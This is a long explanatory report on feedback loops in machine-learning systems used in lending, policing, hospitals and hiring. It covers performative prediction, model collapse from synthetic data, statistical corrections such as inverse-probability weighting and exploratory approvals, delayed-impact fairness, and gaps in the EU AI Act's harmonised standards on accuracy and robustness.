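A hospital's records can understate its model's accuracy, because treatment can make correct warnings look false, or overstate it, because doctors who defer to the model can make false warnings look correct. The hospital therefore has to find out which patients were treated because of an alert and how doctors reached each diagnosis.

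### Does repeated retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In this theory, the distribution of people and outcomes, D(θ), depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model, so if the bank deploys a different model, it will get different data.

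A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. Formally, θₛ is a stable point if

θₛ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₛ)

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges riskier borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's true default risk is 4% plus half of whatever risk the bank estimates. If the bank starts with an estimate of 4%, 6% of the group default. It retrains its model, estimates 6%, and 7% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 7.5%, then 7.75%, and eventually settles at 8%.

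At that point the bank predicts an 8% default rate and 8% of borrowers default, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But half of that risk comes from the bank's own response to its estimate. Neither a calibration test nor another round of retraining would reveal this.

Retraining converges here because each change in the estimate causes a change only half as large in the outcome. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the estimates would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and continue rising. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

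ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The theorem requires the loss to have a positive minimum curvature, γ, and a limit, β, on how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, as in the lending example.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In the paper's example, an event never happens if the model predicts a probability of at least one half, and always happens otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. The hospital that keeps switching its alerts on and off has a milder version of this problem.

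*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update continually also converges to stability. These methods have sublinear regret, meaning that their average disadvantage compared with the best single model in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

But a stable model need not be the most accurate one. Suppose two groups of borrowers have default risks of 30% and 70% before any prediction is made, and each prediction then moves the group's risk further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. (These figures adapt a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues.) The stable model predicts 25% and 75%, and the groups default at those rates. A model that predicts about 17% and 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it moves the default rates to 23% and 77%, which makes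 outcomes easier to predict.

The more accurate model is not better for borrowers in the second group, because more of them now default. Accuracy is a poor goal when a system can increase it by making people's outcomes more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when the data respond weakly to predictions. When the response is stronger, retraining can converge on a very poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for a stable point find the model with the highest loss.

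Stability does not guarantee fairness either. In the website simulation, the second group's share was stable at about 9%. The bank's refusal of seasonal workers is also stable in the ordinary sense, because retraining on approved loans adds no data that would change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some retraining methods may favour models with less variable data and so increase bias. Smaller changes to a model with each update therefore do not prove that the loop is under control.

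### Models trained on model-generated data

The output of generative models, which produce text, images or artificial records, can become training data. A bank might generate artificial records of defaulters under 25 because it has few real ones, or a company might train a résumé screener on applications that candidates wrote with a chatbot. When each generation of models learns from the output of earlier ones, quality can decline, a problem known as model collapse.

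A simple example is a model that learns only the average and variance of some quantity, such as applicants' incomes. It estimates both from 100 real people and generates 100 artificial people, and the next model learns from those. If each model calculates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 100, the variance falls on average by 1% per generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an analysis showing that the variance eventually reaches zero, so every artificial person is identical.

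Unusual cases tend to disappear from the data first. If one applicant in 200 has a very irregular income, a random sample of 100 will include no such applicant about 61% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without such applicants has no information about them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and adds that biased estimates speed it up.

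*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that model collapse comes from discarding real data. In its experiments, models did not collapse when developers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

Estimating a single average shows why this helps. Suppose each generation adds n artificial cases, and call the expected squared error of an estimate from n real cases 1 unit. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds another unit, and the error after 100 generations is 100. If the data accumulate, the second generation's new cases make up only half of the total, the third's a third, and so on. The error is then

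1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …

which never exceeds 1.64, however many generations follow.

In this calculation, an error of 1.64 is far lower than 100 but still higher than the 1 that the developer would get from the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulation can produce a worse final model than training only on real data.

Some researchers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one paper that finds collapse persists even when real and artificial data are mixed, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as losing all information about the original data, whereas other papers use "collapse" for any lasting loss of performance. An error that levels off at 1.64 would count as collapse only under the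 broader definition.

Researchers agree more about the extremes. The August 2026 review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on artificial data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The share needed depends on the model and on how accurate the artificial data are, so there is no single safe percentage.

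Even a small average loss could matter for a high-risk system if it falls mainly on rare cases. If the bank trains a model partly on artificial defaulters, it should therefore test the model on real ones and check the results for unusual applicants separately. A company that builds its résumé screener on someone else's language model has less control, because it may not know how much of that model's training data was generated by other models.

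## How can developers prevent or correct feedback loops?

Feedback loops are easiest to deal with before the system exists. A developer can draw the path from each output to the data the system will later receive, and check at every step whether the new data could reveal a mistake. At the bank, one path ends at a refusal, which produces no repayment record. Others run through the interest rate a borrower pays and through the more expensive loans that refused applicants take elsewhere.

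The drawing may help developers find a better target to predict. A police force could forecast burglaries reported by victims, rather than drug arrests. A hospital can train its model on the results of tests that every patient receives, rather than diagnoses doctors made after seeing an alert. The bank has less choice because it needs to predict defaults. It could include the interest rate as an input and then score everyone at the same standard rate, but this works only if borrowers with similar files have paid different rates.

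The bank should copy the model version, score and decision from its logs into the training data, along with the interest rate and whether staff saw the recommendation first. It should also add each applicant's probability of being approved, because several of the corrections depend on it and it is easy to forget and hard to reconstruct later. AESIA recommends version-control tools for data sets, so that a provider can trace a change in the model's behaviour to a change in its data.

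Before release, the developer can simulate several rounds of retraining. A bank, for example, could take loans from a period when it approved almost everyone, hide the outcomes of applicants the new model would have refused, retrain on the rest, and repeat this for eight simulated quarters. It would then compare the final model with one trained on all the outcomes.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, ran a simulation of this kind with artificial loan applicants. The default rate among applicants the model would approve appeared to be 1.4% when measured on previously accepted applicants, but it was 21% among new applicants. The gap would be smaller at the example bank, which approves most people, but the simulation shows that a lender can badly misjudge a model by testing it only on loans the lender has already made.

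### Correcting the patrol records

In the earlier urn model of policing, an officer finds a crime on 11% of her visits to area A and 10% of her visits to area B, and ends up patrolling only A. Ensign and colleagues prevent this with a simple correction. Whenever the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball has the other area's colour. If A has 90% of the balls, this discards 90% of the new records from A and 10% of those from B.

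If A's share of the balls is x, the probabilities that a day adds a record for each area are:

A: x × 0.11 × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × 0.10 × x

Both contain x(1 − x), which cancels out, so A's share of new records is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.10), or 52.4%, regardless of the current split. Patrols therefore move towards a split of about 52% to 48%.

Old records lose their influence slowly. If crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, A's share still averages 51% after 900 accepted crimes. The method also discards about half of the crimes found when patrols are evenly split, and over four-fifths when the split is 90 to 10. Weighting each crime by 1 divided by the probability that police visit its area makes the same correction without discarding any data. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

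Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data, in 300 one-year simulations. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split, whereas the unfiltered ones varied widely between runs and did not settle on it. The filter changes only the algorithm's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. It should apply only to crimes that officers discover, not to those that residents report.

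The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a crime in either area. Suppose crime is equally common in both, but happens outdoors in A and indoors in B, so the officer finds a crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. The corrected system would send her to A two-thirds of the time.

### Weighting a random sample of refused applicants

The bank can use similar weights if it lends to a few of the people it would normally refuse. Its system flags 1,350 applicants a month. Suppose the bank approves a random 2% of them, which gives 27 extra loans. Each of these borrowers represents 50 flagged applicants and gets a weight of 50. Borrowers whom the system cleared were certain to be approved, so they get a weight of 1. This is called inverse-probability weighting:

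estimated number of defaulters = the sum of 1 / (probability of approval) over all borrowers who default

About 8 of the 27 should default, along with 100 of the borrowers the system cleared. The estimate is then 8 × 50 + 100 × 1 = 500, the true number of would-be defaulters. The bank can now estimate its system's sensitivity (400 / 500, or 80%), which it could not do from ordinary loans.

One month's estimate is very noisy. Chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 13 defaults among the 27 loans, which would put the estimated sensitivity between 67% and 87%. A year of such loans narrows the range to about 77% to 83%.

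The 27 loans cost the bank about €30,500 a month, from 8 defaults at €5,000 each minus €500 profit on each of the other 19. That is 0.8% of the roughly €3.8 million it earns on its other loans. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, choosing the action at random in 8% of cases for nine months lowered the expected result by a similar share, about 0.5%, although the simulation did not measure the full effect on cash.

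Weighting only works if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a lender with a fixed cut-off can fail to find the best rule however much data it collects. In an example based on American credit scores, a new lender breaks even if 70% of its borrowers repay. If it starts by lending only to people with scores above about 650, the rule it learns from their repayments is practically useless, even with data from 10,000 applicants.

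A fixed rule, such as approving every fiftieth applicant the model would refuse, would also work in place of random selection. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest approving everyone the model favours and using chance only below the cut-off, with the probability of approval falling as the estimated risk rises, so that nobody loses a loan by chance. The drawback is that applicants who were very unlikely to be approved get very large weights. If the bank approves one in 1,000 of its riskiest applicants, a single default among them counts as 1,000.

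They tested such policies on artificial data and on the records of American defendants, where the decision was whether to release someone. The exploring policies did slightly worse than a fixed cut-off at first, but had done better overall after about 100 rounds of learning. They also treated white and non-white defendants more equally throughout. However, the records probably had gaps, because courts observe reoffending only among people they release.

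### Can a lender manage without random approvals?

The bank can try to correct its data by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones, but this helps little if some kinds of applicant are missing altogether. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this weighting on real loans because the lender Monedo had approved some applications at random, giving them a sample of all applicants.

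Estimates of a model's AUC based only on accepted loans were typically wrong by 0.12. Reweighting did not help, with an error of 0.13, but a Bayesian method reduced the error to 0.01. This method gives each refused applicant a probability of default, for instance from the lender's current model. It then draws possible outcomes from these probabilities many times and averages the resulting AUCs.

Training a better model was harder. A model trained without refused applicants had an AUC of 0.798. The best method added some refused applicants to the training data with inferred outcomes, which raised the AUC to 0.817. Treating all refused applicants as defaulters lowered it to 0.668. In the simulations, inferring outcomes helped mainly when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, but the example bank approves more than 86%.

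Errors in these methods' starting assumptions also carry over into their results. If the bank assumes that its refused seasonal workers have a 12% risk of default when the true figure is 6%, sampling outcomes at the 12% rate cannot reveal the error. The Monedo results are strong evidence that these methods measure accuracy well on average, but much weaker evidence that they do so for a group the lender always refuses.

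A more cautious approach is to work with a range, though it can be wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 loan applications in 2012. Of the loans it issued that year, 53,367 have a known final outcome, and 8,644 of those ended in default. The default rate for both groups combined would be 2% if all the rejected applicants would have repaid and 89% if none would have.

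In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) train models using narrower ranges. For each refused applicant, the lender states the lowest and highest plausible probability of repayment, and the model is trained to perform well even if the least favourable value in that range is true. In simulated lending, the results were close to those from retraining with every outcome known. Valdrighi et al. also prove that the resulting model stays within a limited distance of the stable model, but this limit loosens as the ranges widen. A lender that knows nothing about seasonal workers has to use a wide range, and would learn more by lending to some of them.

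### Exploring near the threshold

Random approvals can harm the people who receive them. About 8 of the bank's 27 extra borrowers each month will default, which damages their credit records as well as the bank's profit. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also allows lending only if an assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so randomly approving the riskiest applicants may be unlawful.

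The usual way to limit the harm from exploration is to extend it only to people who score just below the threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) sets a lower limit on the scores a lender will consider and adjusts it as the estimates improve. In the paper's simulations, exploring without this limit corrected the data faster and caused fewer mistakes overall. Bounded exploration did better when more weight was given to mistakes on people far below the threshold, whom a loan is most likely to harm.

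For the bank's 300 seasonal workers, exploring near the threshold would also be quicker than the 2% lottery, which would approve only about six of them a month. Suppose the bank instead approves a random 20% of refused applicants with an estimated risk between 9.1% and 15%. It would then approve 60 seasonal workers a month, or 180 in three months. The model predicts about 22 defaults among these 180, but only about 11 occur. If the model were right, a result that low would happen about 1% of the time. The bank still has to wait a year for the outcomes, but it earns €170 on the average loan in the meantime.

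This would not have helped if the model had put the seasonal workers' risk at 20%, because none of them would have qualified. A bank could combine the two methods, exploring often near the threshold and very rarely beyond it, up to whatever limit the law and its own policy allow.

Yang and colleagues also suggest starting with a small loan. This limits the loss for both sides, but the result is less informative, because someone may repay €500 on time and still default on €10,000. In their simulations, small loans corrected the data more slowly and cost less. They also summarise a 2021 analysis by Dennis Wei, which found that a lender should explore less as it learns more.

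Small groups remain a problem. In a test of identifying people who earned over $50,000 in American census data, only 1,080 non-white people earned that much, too few for the method to correct its estimate fully. The method also does not ensure that different groups get an equal share of exploratory approvals, so the bank would have to check this itself.

Most of the recent evidence, including that of Yang and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues, comes from simulations. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also used a simulation, in which a lender narrowed long-run differences between groups partly by approving more high-risk applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues used random approvals at Monedo, a real lender, to test models, but did not follow a feedback loop through several rounds of retraining.

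### Remedies for other kinds of loop

Random approvals deal with the model loop, but other loops may need different remedies.

| Remedy | Loop it addresses | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of refused cases | Model | People who have stopped applying |
| Untreated comparison group | Outcome and individual | Harm to those who go without a useful decision |
| Independent labelling | Model, where people's judgments supply the labels | Outcomes that never occurred |
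| Reserved human-made data | Model, where models learn from generated data | Changes since people made the data |
| Fixed model with reviewed retraining | Slows the model and outcome loops | Gaps in the data, and people's responses to decisions |

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the system. In the earlier hospital example, 40% of flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If the hospital withheld the alert for a random 50 flagged patients, about 20 would deteriorate. The hospital would then have evidence that the risk without an alert is near 40%, not the 20% in its ordinary records, and could train the next model accordingly. But about 10 of those 20 would not have deteriorated if their doctors had seen the alert.

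Few hospitals would accept randomly withholding alerts if they already believed the alerts worked. They can collect some of the same evidence before release by scoring patients for a few months without showing anyone the results. They can also introduce the system ward by ward in random order, so that the later wards serve as a comparison group. After that, a hospital could limit random withholding to patients just above the alert threshold, where doctors are unsure whether an alert helps. None of these methods provides an untreated group of high-risk patients years later, so the evidence about them will gradually go out of date.

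Comparing two systems is easier to justify, but it shows only which one works better. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments in France, in which almost 50,000 job seekers received recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. Because everyone received recommendations, the experiments cannot show how much the recommendations themselves changed what people did.

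Independent labelling means that someone determines the correct answer without seeing the system's output. It works when the answer exists whatever the system decides. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) makes this point about cryptocurrency trading: a trader can later check the price of a token it did not buy, but a refused loan has no repayment outcome to check. In AESIA's false-report example, the provider adds officers' final assessments to the training data. These assessments are independent only if the officers investigate before seeing the system's output and also investigate some of the reports it classified as false.

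A company that trains models on generated text can keep a store of dated, human-written examples and test every new version on them. For a résumé screener, these might be applications from before chatbots became common. The tests would show whether the model was losing its ability to handle unusual careers, but the examples would become less representative of current writing each year. They would also preserve any bias in the original hiring decisions.

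Keeping the model fixed between reviews gives people time to notice a loop, but only if they look at more than accuracy on approved cases. Before each update, the bank's reviewer should compare each group's share of the applications with its share of the training data. AESIA classes periodic retraining as continued learning in its guide, so in its view Article 15's clause on feedback loops still applies.

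Random audits are hardest to defend in policing. Sending officers to randomly chosen streets would give better data, but it would subject residents to stops and searches. A police force can instead correct the records of its existing patrols, as the urn filter does, or use only victims' reports and exclude crimes that officers discover. A victim survey could then show where people report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer. But if officers never visit an area, no weighting can correct for what they would have found there.

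### Equal treatment now and outcomes later

Developers often try to prevent unfair feedback loops by making a system's decisions or error rates equal across groups. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined whether this leaves a disadvantaged group better off later. They considered two lending rules, one requiring equal approval rates across groups and the other requiring equal approval rates among the people in each group who would repay. Either rule can make the disadvantaged group's average credit score rise, stay the same or fall.

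Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 200. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the risk of default is below 20%. Without a fairness rule, the bank would approve 60% of applicants under 25 and 90% of older applicants. The approved young applicants have an average default risk of 4%, so the average score of all young applicants would rise by 24 points.

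Now suppose the bank must approve both groups at the same rate. Because young people are only 8% of applicants, the cheapest way to comply is to raise their approval rate to nearly 90%. If the extra young borrowers have an average risk of 25%, each loses 12.5 points on average, so the group's gain falls to about 20 points. If their average risk were 60%, the group's average would drop by 6 points.

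Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can cause the same harm, and can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, because the ratio of its loss from a default to its gain from a repayment is higher than the borrower's.

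These results do not justify ignoring fairness. The model covers a single round and assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score, so it leaves out cases like the woman who couldn't buy a van for work. The case for equal approval is also stronger when the bank overestimates a group's risk, as with the seasonal workers, because the extra borrowers are then safer than they appear.

As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's later improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes a similar approach but treats later impact as a constraint. The developer defines a measure of that impact, such as the change in borrowers' credit scores, and the method looks for models that keep it within a limit. The method can also limit current error rates. Both approaches need reliable data on what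 happens to people after a decision, and for refused applicants the bank would have to get it from a credit bureau.

### Checking for a loop and testing the remedy

The bank can first compare seasonal workers' share of applications with their share of the training data. If they make up 3% of applications and none of the training data, the bank's decisions are preventing the next model from learning about them. The bank can then compare predicted and actual default rates for seasonal workers in the random sample. A predicted rate of 12% and an actual rate of 6% would show that the model overestimates their risk and that the bank's decisions have been hiding the error.

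The bank can also use the random sample to check whether refusals themselves harm people. It chose at random which flagged applicants to approve, so the approved and refused groups should have had similar prospects. After a year, the bank could compare the credit files of the 324 approved applicants with those of the roughly 15,900 refused. If the refused group's files were worse on average, an individual or feature loop would be likely. Worse files in the approved group would mean that the loans were doing more harm than the refusals.

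The bank could test whether decisions reinforce each other over time by randomly assigning several regions to each of two versions of the model, then retraining each version only on loans from its own regions. If the versions differ more after every update, a feedback loop is a likely cause. Each version needs several regions because regions can also grow more different for economic reasons.

To test a remedy, the bank should keep part of its random sample out of training. Suppose the retrained model puts seasonal workers' risk at 7%, and 6.5% of those in the held-back sample default. The bank should also score the same people with the old model. If the old model still estimates 12%, the new data have corrected the mistake. If it now also estimates 7%, the applicants have changed, and the remedy may have had no effect.

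## How well do the technical standards fit engineering practice?

A bank could test its model, inject faults and lend to a random sample of refused applicants, and still not know whether an authority would consider this enough. EU legislators left that question largely to harmonised standards, but as of December 2026 there is none on accuracy or robustness.

### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, and Tamponi and colleagues give the original deadline as 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, more than a year late. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

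| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft opened for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft opened for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

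CEN planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, prEN 18229-2. The German standards body now lists them as separate projects, both begun on 4 August 2026. The drafters can presumably reuse text from the joint version.

EN 18286 changes little for accuracy and robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* states that "This standard changes everything". Its presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work, and a company can follow excellent procedures and still release a poor model.

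The European Commission could fill the gap itself by writing "common specifications", which give the same presumption. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so but could issue guidance. The draft guidelines described in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on how to meet Article 15.

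AESIA's guides are useful in the meantime because they contain methods and worked examples, but following them gives no presumption of conformity. An authority in another country could reach a different view.

Providers also cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. The European risk-management draft covers harm to people's health, safety and rights, and excludes risks to the organisation. In the bank's case, a loan default is mainly a risk to the bank, while a wrong refusal is a risk to the applicant. A bank that manages credit risk very well may therefore have paid little attention to the risks the Act covers.

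### Duties without thresholds

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems down into 87 duties. Only 27 directly address risks specific to AI, while 40 concern processes and 20 concern documents. In Article 15, however, six of the eight duties address AI risks directly. The article names several kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data, but describes accuracy and robustness only in general terms.

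Providers therefore need technical detail most for Article 15, where the standards bodies have made the least progress. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) does not supply that detail. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but does not specify any acceptable levels.

Suppose two banks use the same system, which wrongly flags 10% of good applicants. One bank has set its limit for this error at 8%, so it has to improve the system. The other has set its limit at 15% and can use the system as it is. Both could be following the draft, as long as each can justify its limit.

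The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials applied it to all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of technical detail was one of the main problems. But more detailed tests would not necessarily remove arbitrary choices. Anyone could repeat the two banks' measurement and get 10%, but that would not settle the disagreement about whether 10% is acceptable.

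Even engineers who work together can read the Act differently. Schnitzer and colleagues had four AI engineers and researchers from one institution classify the 87 duties, after several rounds of practice and refinement of the instructions. Their agreement on which duties address AI-specific risks was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one pair reached only 0.46. Companies without shared instructions will probably differ more, although classifying duties is not the same as meeting them.

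Without a European standard, people who want to turn Article 15 into practical checks have to use other sources. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for robustness and accuracy, and cite a manual for auditors for five of them. Their only check on accuracy is calibration, which is not enough. If the bank's model gave every applicant a 5% risk and 5% of them defaulted, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refuse.

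### One text for every sector

In its summary, CEN describes the planned accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that such a text can be detailed enough and point out that the drafters have received conflicting instructions. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. The Commission leaves more room for detail in its formal request, where it allows specifications for particular uses and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

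JTC 21 has also planned specifications for computer vision and language processing. These could help the developer of a résumé screener but would do little for the bank, whose model uses a table of incomes and debts.

GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI that runs on devices in safety-critical settings, documented its search for usable standards in *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees. Screening by title and scope left 28 published standards and 19 drafts. The team chose two for detailed study, the first two parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on testing neural networks.

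The fall from 886 to two exaggerates the difficulty, because the team started with everything from five committees, including one on general information security. But the selection still took several rounds of expert review, which a small company might not be able to afford. The bank would have found even less if its model used decision trees, since both chosen standards cover only neural networks.

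### Tests of models, duties on systems

Those two standards were a sensible choice for a project about neural networks, but Article 15 applies to the whole system. The bank's model could pass every test in them while its software kept replacing missing credit records with zeros.

Engineers already have methods for testing whole systems. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks, of which only calibration targets the model itself. The others include injecting faults, checking that backup components exist and confirming that a person can take over. The gap is therefore more in the standards than in the techniques. A robustness standard could close much of it by requiring some tests that run from raw input to final decision.

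It would be harder to standardise where a system ends. The bank's tests could stop at its own software or include the credit bureau's feed and the staff who review difficult cases. In Schnurr's hospital example, the fault appears only when two vendors' products are used together. A general standard can require the provider to draw the boundary and justify it. Somebody also has to be responsible for the connection between the two products, and the hospital may be the only party that can see both.

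### Fixed documents, changing systems

The Commission cited the first standard 41 months after requesting the set. A bank that retrains its model every quarter would have released 13 new versions in that time. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A standard that named the best language-model benchmarks of 2023 would therefore be of little use now.

Requirements about process last longer than requirements for specific tests. Setting limits before a test, repeating the test after each update and keeping the previous version will be good practice for any model the bank is likely to use. This is an advantage of general standards, although they leave providers to find suitable tests themselves.

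The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, so a provider that uses a newer method loses the presumption of conformity for the parts it changes. If a robustness standard specified an outdated test, a cautious company might keep using that test for legal reasons after its engineers had found a better one. The company could run both, at extra cost.

### Feedback loops fall between two teams

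Fairness researchers have produced much of the research on feedback loops in lending and policing, but the Act addresses these loops in its paragraph on robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues accordingly list self-reinforcing bias among the technical and cybersecurity risks, and list biased data separately under data governance. The robustness checks from Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection but nothing on feedback loops.

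A company that divides its work in the same way could overlook a feedback loop. In the example of the bank that wrongly refuses seasonal workers, a robustness team changes small details in their applications and gets the same decision each time, so the system passes. A fairness team compares error rates among borrowers with known outcomes, but that group includes no seasonal workers. Both teams have done their usual tests properly, but neither has asked where the next model's training data will come from.

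Splitting the European standard into one part on accuracy and another on robustness could create a similar problem, because feedback loops affect both. The drafters will need to assign feedback loops clearly to one part and refer to them in the other.

### Components from suppliers who disclose little

A company that builds a résumé screener on another company's language model is responsible for the whole system, including the parts it knows little about. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of such a system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It does not specify what information and access that includes, and a small company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

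A standard could help by setting minimum requirements, such as test results for different groups, a fixed version number and advance notice of changes. Until then, the provider can detect some changes itself, for example by running the same 1,000 artificial résumés through the system every night. If 3% of decisions normally differ from one night to the next and 8% differ one morning, the rise is about nine standard errors, so something has almost certainly changed. The comparison does not reveal what changed, but the provider can then suspend automatic decisions and repeat its accuracy tests.

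### The case for general standards

A single accuracy threshold would often be arbitrary. The bank's system had a precision of about 30%, but 47% at a lender with twice the default rate. A legal minimum of 40% would therefore let that lender use the system but not the bank. A minimum for the share of defaulters caught would be no better on its own, because a bank could meet it by refusing every applicant.

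Other product rules also rely on risk management. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Machine builders assess and reduce the risks of each design. Schnitzer and colleagues see the Act as part of this tradition, in which legislators set broad requirements and leave fast-changing technical details to standards.

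The comparison is weaker than it looks because those industries also have more specific standards. The first layer of machinery standards covers basic concepts, the second covers hazards and safeguards common to many machines, and the third covers particular types of machine. The builder of an industrial press can therefore look up requirements for presses. The bank has nothing comparable for credit scoring, so the machinery example supports starting with general standards but not relying on them alone.

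### Sector standards, benchmarks and sandboxes

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system of this kind for AI. General standards would set common principles and terms. Standards for each sector would list likely disturbances, their causes and suitable remedies. The standards organisations would also keep an online collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could suggest additions.

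A standard for credit scoring could make results easier to compare by defining default, setting how long lenders must wait before measuring it, and requiring them to report how they estimated outcomes for refused applicants. Such definitions can strongly affect results, as they did for the Epic sepsis model. But even a detailed standard would probably not specify how many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one default.

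Writing standards for individual sectors would also take time. Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and most include several uses. The general standards have already taken more than three years, so a full set of sector standards is very unlikely by December 2027. It would make sense to start with uses that many providers share, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

The online collection could be updated much faster than a standard, but it would have less legal force because providers' suggestions would only be informative. The Commission would still have to review and cite a text to create a presumption of conformity. Companies would also have an incentive to suggest tests that their own products pass. Tamponi and colleagues mention a similar catalogue kept by the OECD, an international economic organisation, and note that it is out of date. A European version would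 need paid staff to check new entries and remove old ones.

Shared benchmarks are hard to build for lending, because a fair test set would need data from lenders that, like Monedo, had approved some applicants at random. Vendors could also tune their models to the test set if it were public, so an independent body would have to keep it secret and run the models itself.

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under the supervision of a national authority. A bank could use one to discuss its limits with the authority before relying on them. Tamponi and colleagues cite concerns that a single sandbox cannot meet the needs of every sector. A sandbox helps only the companies that take part unless the authority publishes its reasoning. If it explained why it had accepted one bank's limit for wrong refusals, other banks would have a precedent.

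### Who can read the standards, and who writes them

CEN and CENELEC standards are under copyright, and the two organizations' national members sell them. Tamponi and colleagues think this is one reason researchers use so many definitions of robustness.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. It held that such standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that this duty applies only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that view, the duty has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not cover the drafts on accuracy and robustness. A developer who wants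 to prepare early may therefore have to pay for a draft that could still change.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, saying it must refuse access to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) shows that the Court has not settled this point. The judgment concerned finished and approved standards, and the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process.

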